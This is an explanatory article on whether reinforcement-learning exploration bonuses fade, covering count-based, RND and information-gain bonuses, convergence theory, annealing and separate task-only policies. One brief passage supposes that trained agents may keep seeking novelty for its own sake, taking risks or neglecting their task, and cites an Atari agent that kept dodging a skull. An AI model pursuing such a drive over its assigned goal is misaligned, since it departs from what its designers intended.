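# Do exploration bonuses fade? The case that curiosity rewards stay bounded and transient, and its limits in open worlds

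## What exploration bonuses are, and what "bounded" and "transient" can mean

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that a reinforcement-learning system computes for itself when it reaches an unfamiliar state or makes a surprising observation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its rule for choosing actions (its policy) to collect more reward over time. The task reward, or extrinsic reward, expresses what the designer wants done. The exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward because it comes from the learning system itself. Designers intend it to help the agent search. The bonus may fade as the agent learns, or it may continue to shape what the agent does.

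### Why agents need help to explore

Trial and error works well when rewards come often, because an agent that usually takes the best action it knows, and occasionally a random one, soon finds some reward and can learn from it. Random actions fail when a reward arrives only after a long, specific sequence of moves.

The standard illustration of the problem is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) use in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. The player crosses rooms full of traps and gets a reward only for finding an object, such as a key, or reaching a room's exit. The first level has 24 rooms. DQN, the system that made Atari games a common benchmark, scored 0% of the human average, and OpenAI notes that this was the only game in the original DQN work with that score. An agent pressing buttons at random picks up the first key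 once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*.

Agents did better with exploration bonuses. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a bonus to a DQN-style agent, which then learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. Two years later, Burda and colleagues used a different bonus to train an agent that reached a mean score of 8,152. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without the bonus, and the average human score was 4,753.

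### The reward formula

Nearly all these methods share one formula:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The number β is the bonus coefficient. When β = 0, the agent learns from the task reward alone. Designers can anneal β, which means lowering it on a schedule during training, usually towards zero. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that agents typically train on the total reward, while researchers measure performance on the task reward only. The formula is still used, for instance in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025).

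An agent given a bonus optimises something other than the reward the designer wrote down. One family of extra rewards provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns every state a score, called its potential, and adds to the agent's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, so the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, note that the two modern bonuses they study lack this form and may therefore alter the optimal policy. How long such a change lasts depends on how the bonus behaves over time, which varies by type of bonus.

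### Ways of measuring novelty

The oldest method is a count-based bonus, which falls with the number of visits n to a state, usually as 1/√n or 1/n. Under the square-root rule, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Bellemare and colleagues justify the square root by noting that uncertainty about a state's rewards and consequences also shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn there. They also cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no method whose bonus stays below a multiple of 1/n can guarantee near-optimal learning, because the bonus fades too fast and the agent explores too little.

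Counting breaks down when an agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, as with video images. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a model that assigns a probability to each observation. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to an image before learning from it, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same image immediately afterwards. The pseudo-count is

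N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, and the image counts as fairly new. If the probability hardly changes, the pseudo-count is large. Images that resemble familiar ones get higher pseudo-counts. In a test on the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, the chicken had stood at the start about 140,000 times and reached the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts preserved that order and grew in proportion to the real counts on average, though they were much smaller.

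A prediction-error bonus uses a model instead of counts. The agent trains the model to predict some feature of its experience, often the next observation, and receives the model's error as its bonus. The closely related surprise bonus is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two as the same idea. Errors tend to fall as the agent gains similar experience, but they can stay high for reasons unrelated to novelty, mainly because some events are random and unpredictable.

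Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, is a prediction-error bonus designed to avoid that trap. It has four steps:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and freeze it. This is the target.
2. Create a second network, the predictor.
3. Feed both networks each observation the agent makes, and train the predictor to copy the target's output.
4. Use the squared difference between the two outputs as the bonus.

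The target's output is arbitrary but always the same for the same input, so the predictor's task involves no randomness. The predictor does well on observations like those in its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. In a test of this, a predictor was trained on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the lower its error on new images of that digit. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says it is unclear how fast the RND bonus falls with each visit, because the rate depends on the learning dynamics of neural networks.

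Each of these measures also needs a memory span. A lifelong bonus, which some papers call global, compares an experience with everything in the agent's training. An episodic bonus compares it only with the current episode (one run of the game or task), then resets. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two in a game where the agent must cross several rooms with lava walls, using bonuses based on how often the agent had visited each map position. When every episode used the same map, the average reward was 0.99 with the lifelong bonus and 0.83 with the episodic one. When every episode had a new map, the averages were 0.00 and 0.87. The lifelong bonus treated positions visited on old maps as familiar on new ones, although what lay there had changed.

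The episodic bonus, however, did much worse than the lifelong bonus in a single fixed maze with many dead ends. It averaged 0.10, against 0.96, because every dead end counts as new again at the start of each episode.

### Five claims in two words

People who call exploration bonuses bounded and transient may have any of five claims in mind:

1. The bonus per step has a ceiling.
2. The bonus for a given experience shrinks with repetition.
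3. The bonus per step, averaged over time, goes to zero.
4. The task reward outweighs the bonus where the two conflict.
5. The behaviour that the bonus encouraged ends when the bonus ends.

"Bounded" can mean that the bonus has a maximum value, or, more strongly, that the task reward outweighs it. "Transient" can mean that the bonus for a single experience fades, that the average bonus fades over the long run, or that the bonus's effect on the agent's behaviour fades. A bonus can meet one of these definitions but not another, so each needs its own evidence.

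Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which can never exceed 0.5, its value when the pseudo-count N̂ is zero. The surprise bonus has no upper limit. Measured in bits, it is about 20 for an event to which the model gave one chance in a million, and about 30 for one chance in a billion. It still shrinks towards zero as the event repeats, if the model can learn to predict the event.

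A bounded bonus can still outweigh the task reward. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) gives a toy example in which a few states each carry a bonus of 1 and the last of them also carries a task reward of 10. An agent can get stuck moving among the early states and never reach the last. With a discount factor γ, a number below one that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, an unending bonus of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Reaching the last state is worth 11, and only once. The bonus is small on every step but dominates because it never shrinks. Annealing β is one of the remedies the paper lists.

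Shrinking with repetition also doesn't guarantee that the agent's average bonus will fall. Even if a count-based bonus falls exactly as it should, an agent that can always find a state it has never visited collects the full first-visit bonus each time, so its average never drops. With an episodic bonus, the agent does not even need new states. Badia and colleagues observe that in their design, a state the agent has visited thousands of times earns the same episodic bonus as a brand-new one, provided both are equally new within the current episode.

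But a bonus can run out even in a changing world, depending on what the designer counts as the same state. In the experiment with lava walls, the maps kept changing but offered few new positions, so a lifelong bonus based on positions could fade.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example that separates a bonus's long-run average from its influence. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off the display. If the agent plays instead, the display keeps showing digits and randomly chosen colours by a rule the agent already knows. There is no task reward.

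With a count-based bonus of the 1/√n kind, the average per step goes to zero whatever the agent does, although the total over unlimited time is infinite. With a surprise bonus, each colour on the display is worth one bit however long the agent has watched, because each is a fair coin flip. Either bonus can draw the agent to the display. For any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total count-based bonus skips the inspection and so gives up the one chance to learn the answer at startup. A bonus can therefore determine an irreversible choice early on even if its average goes to zero. This result applies to policies that maximise the bonus exactly, which an agent in training may not do.

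The claim about behaviour concerns the agent after training as well as the reward. A bonus affects an agent by changing the weights of its neural network. Setting β to zero stops the bonus from changing the weights further but does not undo earlier changes, so old habits disappear only if continued training on the task removes them. There is some evidence that habits change with the bonus while training continues. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone and found that game scores rose as the agents discovered objects but did not stay consistently high, because handling the same objects again was no longer novel. Badia and colleagues used a bonus designed not to vanish, and they write that the resulting exploratory behaviour "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore trained one network to represent a family of policies with different values of β, including one with β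 = 0 that pursues only the task.

### The skeptical view and two replies

Skeptics doubt that exploration bonuses have lasting effects. They argue that as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, the bonus disappears and only the task reward drives learning. Badia and colleagues describe this as the usual design and call it "a sensible idea", even though they depart from it. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes intrinsic signals as naturally diminishing for familiar states, which amounts to a built-in schedule for exploration. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that one class of bonuses converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. They add that other bonuses have no such guarantee, and that a persistent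 one may bias the agent away from the best policy for the task. Skeptics can reply that if a bonus does not fade by itself, the designer, who sets β, can anneal it.

One reply is that an agent may never run out of new things to find. The theory is cleanest for environments with a limited number of states, and most of the famous experiments use games that an agent can mostly explore. Aubret and colleagues remarked in 2019 that the field still needed to compare its methods in very large or infinite environments such as Minecraft.

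The other reply is that training may leave the agent with a taste for novelty, so that it seeks new experience for its own sake even after the bonus is gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* offers a human precedent, arguing that evolution may have given people a liking for novelty because exploring was useful, "but now we explore for its own sake". It also warns against assuming that every rational agent must share this trait, since an ideal agent could explore without liking novelty.

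The question matters for safety because an agent that seeks novelty for its own sake could take risks or neglect its task to find it. Leaving curiosity out may not be an option, since Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, lists an innate drive for curiosity among the things plausibly essential for general intelligence. Burda and colleagues saw a harmless version of this risk-taking in Montezuma's Revenge. Once their agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates, perhaps because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remained rare in its experience.

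## The case that bonuses fade as the agent learns

The strongest support for the skeptical view comes from theory that predates the Atari experiments. Researchers wanted to know how many mistakes an agent must make while learning an unfamiliar environment, and count-based bonuses were part of their answer. In their algorithms, the bonus measures what the agent does not yet know, so it shrinks as the agent learns.

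### Where the count bonus comes from

Suppose a gambler has several slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. In a method called interval estimation, the gambler keeps a running average for each machine, adds a margin of error, and always plays the machine with the highest sum. A machine can have the highest sum because it pays well or because the gambler has hardly tried it. After n plays of a machine, its margin is proportional to 1/√n, so the gambler soon stops choosing a poor machine.

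Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, carried the idea over to environments with many states. Their simpler algorithm, MBIE-EB, gives every action in every state an estimated value:

value = average reward so far + γ × expected value of the next state + β/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. Since the value of the next state includes the bonuses available from there on, the agent will pass through familiar states to reach an action it has rarely tried.

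Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within a small margin ε of the best possible one on all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows polynomially, meaning like a fixed power and not exponentially, with the number of states and actions, the precision required and how far ahead the agent looks. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. If β is large enough, the agent almost never undervalues an action.
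2. Once the agent has tried an action in a state m times, its estimates for that action are accurate and the remaining bonus is small. Call such an action known.
3. If the agent's plan will probably involve only known actions, the plan is close to optimal. The agent picked it for its high value, and the bonus now hardly inflates that value.
4. If the plan has a fair chance of reaching an unknown action, the agent may lose reward, but it also gains data. Every unknown action becomes known after m tries, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

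Step 4 is the core of the skeptical case: an agent can't chase this bonus without using it up.

The guarantee does not cover timing, though. Strehl and Littman point out that an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment, and that any learner will make new mistakes when it gets there. An agent could therefore behave well for a very long time and then start exploring again.

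The bonus in the proof doesn't reach zero either, because the algorithm stops counting after m tries of an action, which leaves a permanent bonus of β/√m for each action. The proof makes m large enough that these leftover bonuses together distort the agent's values by no more than a fraction of ε. So the theorem supports the claim that the task reward comes to outweigh the bonus, without requiring the bonus to vanish. Strehl and Littman froze the counts mainly to make the analysis work. In their experiments the algorithm did better when m was very large or infinite, and with infinite m the bonus for an action the agent keeps taking does go to zero.

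### A faster-fading bonus

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, studied a bonus of β/(1 + n), where n counts both real observations and imaginary ones that represent the agent's prior beliefs. A 1/√n bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimate may still be. A 1/n bonus instead tracks how much the agent could learn from its next try, because one more observation can shift the estimate by only about 1/n.

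Kolter and Ng compared their agent with a Bayes-optimal one, which starts from the same beliefs, updates them correctly and accounts exactly for the value of new information over the next H steps. They proved that their agent performs within ε of the Bayes-optimal agent on all but a polynomial number of steps. Their proof sets β to 2H² and freezes each count at 4H³/ε. Once a count reaches that limit, the bonus is at most ε/(2H) per step, or ε/2 over all H steps.

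This is a weaker guarantee than Strehl and Littman's, because a Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best policy. If searching for it would lose more reward than it could gain within H steps, the agent is right to stop. Kolter and Ng's negative result, which Bellemare and colleagues cite, applies to any bonus that stays below β/nᵖ, where β is fixed and p is greater than ½. For each such bonus, there is some environment in which the agent may never reach the best policy.

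Kolter and Ng's proof uses two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The other pays a known, fixed amount slightly below 3/4. With at least 15% probability, bad luck at some point lowers the first machine's average by more than the shrunken bonus can make up for. The agent then switches to the fixed machine, learns nothing there, and never goes back. The loss is small, about 0.019 per play by their formula for a 1/n bonus with β = 2.5.

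Kolter and Ng's agent, whose bonus fades faster, collected more reward than MBIE-EB in a small test. The two were compared on a chain of five states, where the agent's action misfired a fifth of the time, over 5,000 steps and averaged across 500 runs. Kolter and Ng tuned β for each algorithm and found that 2.5 was best for both, whereas the value in their proof would have been 72. They say the coefficient a proof needs is usually much larger than the one that works best. This helps the skeptic's case, since a smaller bonus also loses its influence sooner.

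Later work has greatly improved the guarantees. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, replaced the added bonus with a blend:

reward = (1 − P) × estimated task reward + P × uncertainty

The weight P on the agent's uncertainty is itself proportional to that uncertainty, so both shrink as evidence accumulates, and the agent turns to the task. Ma and Lee proved that for small ε the number of poor steps is close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. Take an environment with 100 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the highest possible value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Strehl and Littman's limit on poor steps is about 4 × 10¹⁶ and Ma and Lee's is just under 10⁹. Both figures are worst-case limits and don't predict what an agent would do, but they show that "a limited number of steps" can be very large and that better analysis and algorithms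 have lowered the limit.

### What the bonus adds up to

It is easy to slide from "the bonus shrinks to zero" to "the agent can only ever collect a finite amount of it". For the usual count-based bonuses, the second statement is false. With β = 1, the total from n visits to one state is

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≈ 2√n

for the 1/√n bonus, and

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n

for the 1/n bonus. Both totals grow without limit. What goes to zero is the average per visit, which is about 2/√n in the first case and (ln n)/n in the second.

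Suppose an environment has 10,000 states and the agent visits them all equally often:

| Steps taken | Visits per state | 1/√n: bonus now | 1/√n: average so far | 1/n: bonus now | 1/n: average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The agent takes a hundred times as many steps in the last row as in the row before it, but its total 1/√n bonus is only about eleven times as large, at just under 2 million compared with 186,000.

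An agent collects the most of this bonus by visiting all states equally often, because each visit to a state earns less than the one before. With S states and T steps, no behaviour can earn more than 2√(ST) in total, or 2√(S/T) per step on average. This limit applies even to an agent that ignores its task and pursues only the bonus.

The growing total also has a limited effect on behavior, because an agent chooses its actions for the reward still to come. If no state currently has a bonus above b, the discounted value of all future bonuses is at most b/(1 − γ). With b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, as after the hundred million steps in the table, that is 1, while a task that yields a reward of 1 on every step has a value of 100. The task value of the policy that is best for the combined reward can therefore be at most 1 below that of the best task policy. If the best task policy beats every other policy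 by more than 1, the bonus no longer affects which policy is best, even though it is still positive and its total is still growing. This requires the bonus to be small everywhere the agent could go, including places it has seldom visited.

A bonus of 1/n² has a finite total, never more than 1.65 per state. But any steadily falling count bonus with a finite total must fall faster than 1/n, so Kolter and Ng's negative result applies, and the agent may settle permanently on a suboptimal policy. With a fixed β, a count bonus must have an infinite total to keep Strehl and Littman's kind of guarantee.

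### Information gain can have a finite total

Some bonuses have a finite total. An agent can receive a bonus for information gain, which measures how much an observation changes its beliefs about the environment. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) defines this gain as the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the agent's beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before. The paper proves that expected gains are additive, so the gain an agent expects from a long series of steps is the sum of the gains it expects from each step.

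They also proved that the expected gain from an action equals the mutual information between the unknown facts and the coming observation. Mutual information is the uncertainty before the observation minus the average uncertainty left after it, with uncertainty measured as entropy. Over a whole lifetime this gives

expected total gain = entropy of the initial beliefs − expected entropy of the final beliefs

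If the agent is choosing among separate possibilities that it could list, entropy can't go below zero, so the expected total bonus is at most the entropy the agent started with.

An agent in one of 1,024 equally likely mazes starts with 10 bits of entropy. If every look around a corner rules out half of the remaining mazes, each look gives a bonus of 1 bit. After ten looks the agent knows which maze it is in, and the bonus is zero. Other routes may take longer, but none has an expected total bonus above 10 bits, so after a million steps the expected average is at most 0.00001 bits per step. The coloured display that Viteri and colleagues describe is an endless source of bonus for surprise, but it would give this agent no bonus because the agent already knows the rule behind the colours.

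The finite total depends on the initial entropy being finite. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The expected gain from T tosses grows in proportion to log T, without limit. The agent can always learn another decimal place of the coin's chance of heads, though each one takes about a hundred times as many tosses as the last. The average gain per toss still goes to zero, so this case resembles the 1/n bonus.

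The limit also holds only on average over the environments the agent considers possible, so a particular run can exceed it. Sun and colleagues simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rose throughout, while the distance between the initial and current beliefs rose and fell, and the two ended far apart. An agent rewarded for each gain collects the sum, which includes the gains from changing its mind and changing it back. The entropy limit does not apply if the agent's initial beliefs rule out the environment it is actually in.

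### Fading as a design rule

Some researchers require bonuses to fade. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calls a bonus asymptotically consistent if it goes to zero as the number of visits goes to infinity. The paper introduced the term to criticise bonuses that reward an agent for changing its surroundings. Opening a door greatly changes what the agent observes, no matter how many times the agent has done it before. The agent can therefore always collect more bonus by opening doors, so its final policy may not be the one that collects the most task reward.

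Their own bonus compares the visit counts N of the state the agent leaves and the state it enters:

bonus = 1/N(new state) − 1/N(old state), or zero if that is negative

The agent receives the bonus only the first time it enters a state in an episode. Stepping from a state with 100 visits into one with 2 earns 0.49, and stepping back earns nothing. Once the counts have reached 2,000 and 1,000, the same step earns 0.0005. The bonus is therefore largest at the edge of the explored region and disappears once there is nothing left to explore. Although it fades, it was strong enough for Zhang and colleagues' agent to solve the 12 hardest tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, within 120 million steps. The proof that the bonus vanishes assumes exact visit counts, but Zhang and colleagues estimated the counts with random network distillation.

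Caron and colleagues (2025) argue that designers must build bonuses that help early in training and fade to zero once the agent has learned its environment. Where their convergence proof applies, the value of every state with the information-gain bonus included converges to its value under the task reward alone. The agent therefore ends up solving the original problem without anyone having to switch the bonus off.

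They also calculate how fast this happens for one standard kind of model. With n observations, the bonus shrinks at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of dimensions in the model's input and α describes how smooth the environment's behaviour is. For very smooth environments the rate approaches the familiar 1/√n. With α = 1 and two dimensions, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data. With eight dimensions it takes about a thousand times as much. An agent that chooses its observations well may beat this rate, which applies to data gathered passively. Still, a proof that a bonus converges to zero is compatible with a bonus that stays sizeable for the whole of a realistic training run.

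### Measured decay

The best-known measurements of fading are in *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020), which aimed to prevent it. *RIDE* trained agents in MiniGrid's MultiRoom tasks, where the agent has to open a series of doors to reach a goal and the maze changes every episode. In a version with twelve rooms, the average values of three bonuses fell very low early in training: a count-based bonus, random network distillation, and ICM, a prediction-error bonus that ignores features of the scene unrelated to the agent's actions.

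RIDE, the paper's own bonus, did not fade in this way and was still higher than the other bonuses after 100 million frames. It rewards the agent for how much its action changes a learned summary of the scene, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. That count resets with every episode, so RIDE lacks the lasting decay that asymptotic consistency requires.

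Raileanu and Rocktäschel considered the decay a defect. Their method, RIDE, was the only one in the study to solve the hardest tasks, and they argue that agents with the other bonuses got stuck in part of the maze once the signal had faded. In another experiment that supports this, they trained agents for 50 million frames on the bonus alone, in a task with ten rooms. When the maze was always the same, the count-based and RND agents reached the ninth room and the ICM agent reached the sixth. With a new maze in every episode, the count-based agent reached only the fourth room, the RND agent the third and the ICM agent the second, while the RIDE agent explored all ten.

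So a low bonus does not prove that an agent has learned its environment, because the agent may only be keeping to places it knows, a possibility that Raileanu and Rocktäschel mention themselves. Either explanation is enough to support the narrow claim that bonuses fade. But a skeptic who claims that the bonus fades because it has helped the agent learn also needs evidence of the learning.

The same study reports the average bonus for different actions late in training. In an easier task with seven rooms, which all the agents learned to solve, the trained RND agent received an average bonus of 0.0032 for opening a door, 0.0031 for turning and 0.0026 for moving forward. The RIDE agent received 0.0490, 0.0071 and 0.0181. Each method has its own scale, so only the proportions can be compared. RND's bonus had become nearly equal across these actions. In episodes of fixed length, an equal bonus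 for every action gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another, so a bonus can lose its influence by evening out as well as by shrinking.

Other critics agree that the bonuses fade. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, lists vanishing rewards among the drawbacks of both count-based and prediction-error methods, and concludes that they "cannot provide sustainable exploration incentives". This helps the skeptic's case because Yuan was proposing a replacement and would have preferred a bonus that lasts.

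In 2025, Caron and colleagues measured three possible bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to get out of a valley. They added random noise to the car's motion and trained several neural networks to predict what would happen next. The disagreement among the networks estimated the first bonus, expected information gain. The other two were prediction error and entropy, a measure of how uncertain the networks' combined prediction was. All three were recorded every 64 steps, each time the networks were updated. Information gain fell steadily towards zero, but prediction error and entropy levelled off at higher values because no amount of data makes noise predictable. The car was moving at random during these measurements, so they show that information gain fades as data accumulate, but not how it behaves when an agent seeks it out.

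Caron and colleagues then let agents plan ahead with these bonuses. With information gain, the bonus that faded, the agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was constant and in 18 of 20 when it varied from place to place. With entropy as the bonus, it succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively.

### What the case assumes

All of these results require an environment that is finite or that the agent can compress into something finite. The ceiling of 2√(S/T) falls only if the number of steps grows faster than the number of states, so it doesn't fall if new states appear as fast as the agent acts. In practice, the requirement applies more to the agent's description of the environment than to the environment itself. Pseudo-counts, for instance, can grow even if no image repeats exactly. For information gain, Sun and colleagues conclude that the total information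 in the environment, or its growth rate, must be limited. They construct a case in which ever richer slot machines become available so quickly that even the discounted total is infinite.

For a bonus to fade, the agent must also be able to learn what the bonus measures. Prediction error stays above zero if the model is too weak for its task or if part of the task is random, as in the noisy Mountain Car. Information gain can fade despite noise, but Caron and colleagues' proof requires that the agent's initial beliefs assign some probability to environments very close to the true one.

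Finally, the agent's memory has to last. In MBIE-EB the count n never goes down, so every visit reduces the bonus permanently. A neural network used in place of counts doesn't guarantee this, because later training can overwrite what it learned about places the agent hasn't seen for a while.

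## The case that designers keep the bonus small, separate or removable

Where those assumptions fail, a bonus may not fade by itself. Skeptics can still argue that designers can limit it, because it reaches the agent only through a reward formula that people write. The designer can keep the bonus small, reduce it on a schedule, confine it to a policy that nobody deploys, or rewrite it so that it can't change which policy is best.

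### Small coefficients and annealing

Designers often tune β by hand, training with several values and keeping the one that works best on the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues chose 0.03 this way. When they tried 0.1 in the two settings that responded most to the bonus, training collapsed in both. For Never Give Up, Badia and colleagues found that a maximum β of 0.3 gave better average scores than 0.2 or 0.5 on three games where exploration is hard. On five games with frequent rewards, the choice made little difference. This tuning rules out bonuses large enough to hurt the task score, at least on the tasks the designer tests.

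A small bonus can still have a large effect. In one version of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks with a penalty, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, but one bonus only 0.3 times the size of the penalty got agents there. The effect was welcome in that case, but it shows that comparing the sizes of two rewards doesn't show which one shapes behaviour.

Designers can also anneal β instead of fixing it. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, tested a schedule of this form:

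β(t) = A + (K − A) / (1 + e^(−16B(1 − t/F)))²⁰

K is the starting value, A is the final value, F is the planned number of training steps, and B controls how gradually the value falls. For RND they used K = 0.05 and B = 0.5, with A a hundredth of K. The table gives β at five points in training. The last column is based on the assumption that, throughout training, the bonus averages 1 per step before multiplication by β and the task reward averages 0.05.

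| Training completed | β | Bonus as a share of total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0497 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.0476 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.0349 | 41% |
| 75% | 0.0044 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.0005 | 1% |

Most of the fall comes between the halfway and three-quarter marks of training, and β never quite reaches zero. The shares also depend on the agent having found the task reward, because until it does, the bonus makes up all of its reward at any β above zero.

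Other systems lower the bonus weight β along different curves. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies β by the same fraction at every step. *DreamSAC* (2026) lowers the weight of an RND bonus linearly but raises the weight of a second bonus to replace it, so annealing a bonus doesn't always leave only the task reward. Designers can also change how fast the bonus itself fades. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) does this by adding more or less than 1 to the count at each visit, or by changing the prediction model's learning rate.

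Andres and colleagues compared their schedule with a constant β on five MiniGrid tasks, with three runs of each combination. With RND, annealing cut the training needed to reach the best possible average reward from 10.8 to 9.2 million steps in a task with a key and a locked door. With a count-based bonus, only the annealed version solved that task within 30 million steps. But agents using RIDE, the bonus for changing the scene, took about twice as long with annealing in the two easiest mazes. With a constant β, they reached the best possible reward on all five tasks, so a bonus that stays on does not always keep an agent from mastering its task.

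Andres and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule, which lowers β whenever the agent's latest batch of experience earns less bonus than its average so far. With this rule, RND needed only 6.0 million steps in the key task. But RIDE, which had solved a large seven-room maze in 4.0 million steps with a constant β, failed to solve it in 30 million. They suspected that the high bonuses of early training had distorted the average, and averaging over only the latest 1,000 batches fixed the problem.

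How fast the bonus decays can matter a great deal. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) tested decay rates in a twelve-room maze. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the bonus had almost disappeared before the agent found any goal, and in some runs it learned little. At half that rate, the bonus was still large late in training and distracted the agent from the task.

In the hardest test, annealing took away a bonus the agents still needed. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with an RND bonus that fell linearly to zero at the halfway point of training, following a method called PIES. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and did not recover in the remaining half of training. The bonus did lose its influence when it ended, but the agents also lost some good play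 that it had been supporting.

Annealing also takes effect with a delay. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that changing the coefficient β affects only future rewards, while the agent's value estimates still contain bonuses it received earlier. Suppose an agent values a corridor at 8, and 5 of that comes from bonuses it collected when the corridor was new. Setting β to zero leaves the estimate at 8 until further training corrects it.

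### Separate values and separate policies

Morere and Ramos avoid the delay by keeping two sets of estimates. One, Q, predicts future task reward, and the other, U, predicts future bonus. The agent takes the action with the highest

Q + κU

where κ plays the part of β but acts on the agent's choices and not on its rewards. Setting κ to zero stops the exploration at once, with no retraining. What remains may not be the best task policy, however. In their equations, Q predicts the task reward that will follow if the agent goes on acting on the mixture of Q and U. An agent that suddenly follows Q alone is relying on predictions about a different way of behaving, and may need more training to correct them.

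Never Give Up learns the task-only policy from the start. Its bonus has an episodic part and a lifelong part:

bonus = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The episodic part is roughly 1/√n, where n counts similar states in the current episode. The factor α comes from RND and is high for observations that are unusual compared with all of training. As the agent becomes familiar with the game, α loses its influence, but the multiplier never drops below 1. The lifelong part can therefore raise the bonus up to fivefold but never reduce it below the episodic part, which resets every episode. Badia and colleagues relied on their family of policies to keep this lasting bonus out of the final policy. They chose 32 values of β, from 0 to 0.3, and gave the network the current value as an input. Many copies of the agent played with different values, and the network learned each policy from its own mixture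 of task reward and bonus.

Badia and colleagues take all their main scores from the policy with β = 0, which pursues only the task reward. The policies with higher β explore the game, and the task-only policy benefits from what they find because it shares their network. In Pong, the task-only policy scored 19.6, compared with 14.6 for humans and −9.4 for an agent whose single policy always followed the bonus. In many other games, including Q\*bert, the policies ended up behaving similarly whatever their β.

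When the task-only and exploratory policies share a network, what it learns for the bonus can interfere with the task. In Breakout, the task-only policy scored 533, while R2D2, the agent on which Never Give Up is based, scored 838 without any bonus. Badia and colleagues attribute the gap to this interference. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the most exploratory policy outscored the task-only one, which had failed to learn some long sequences of moves that bring a reward only much later.

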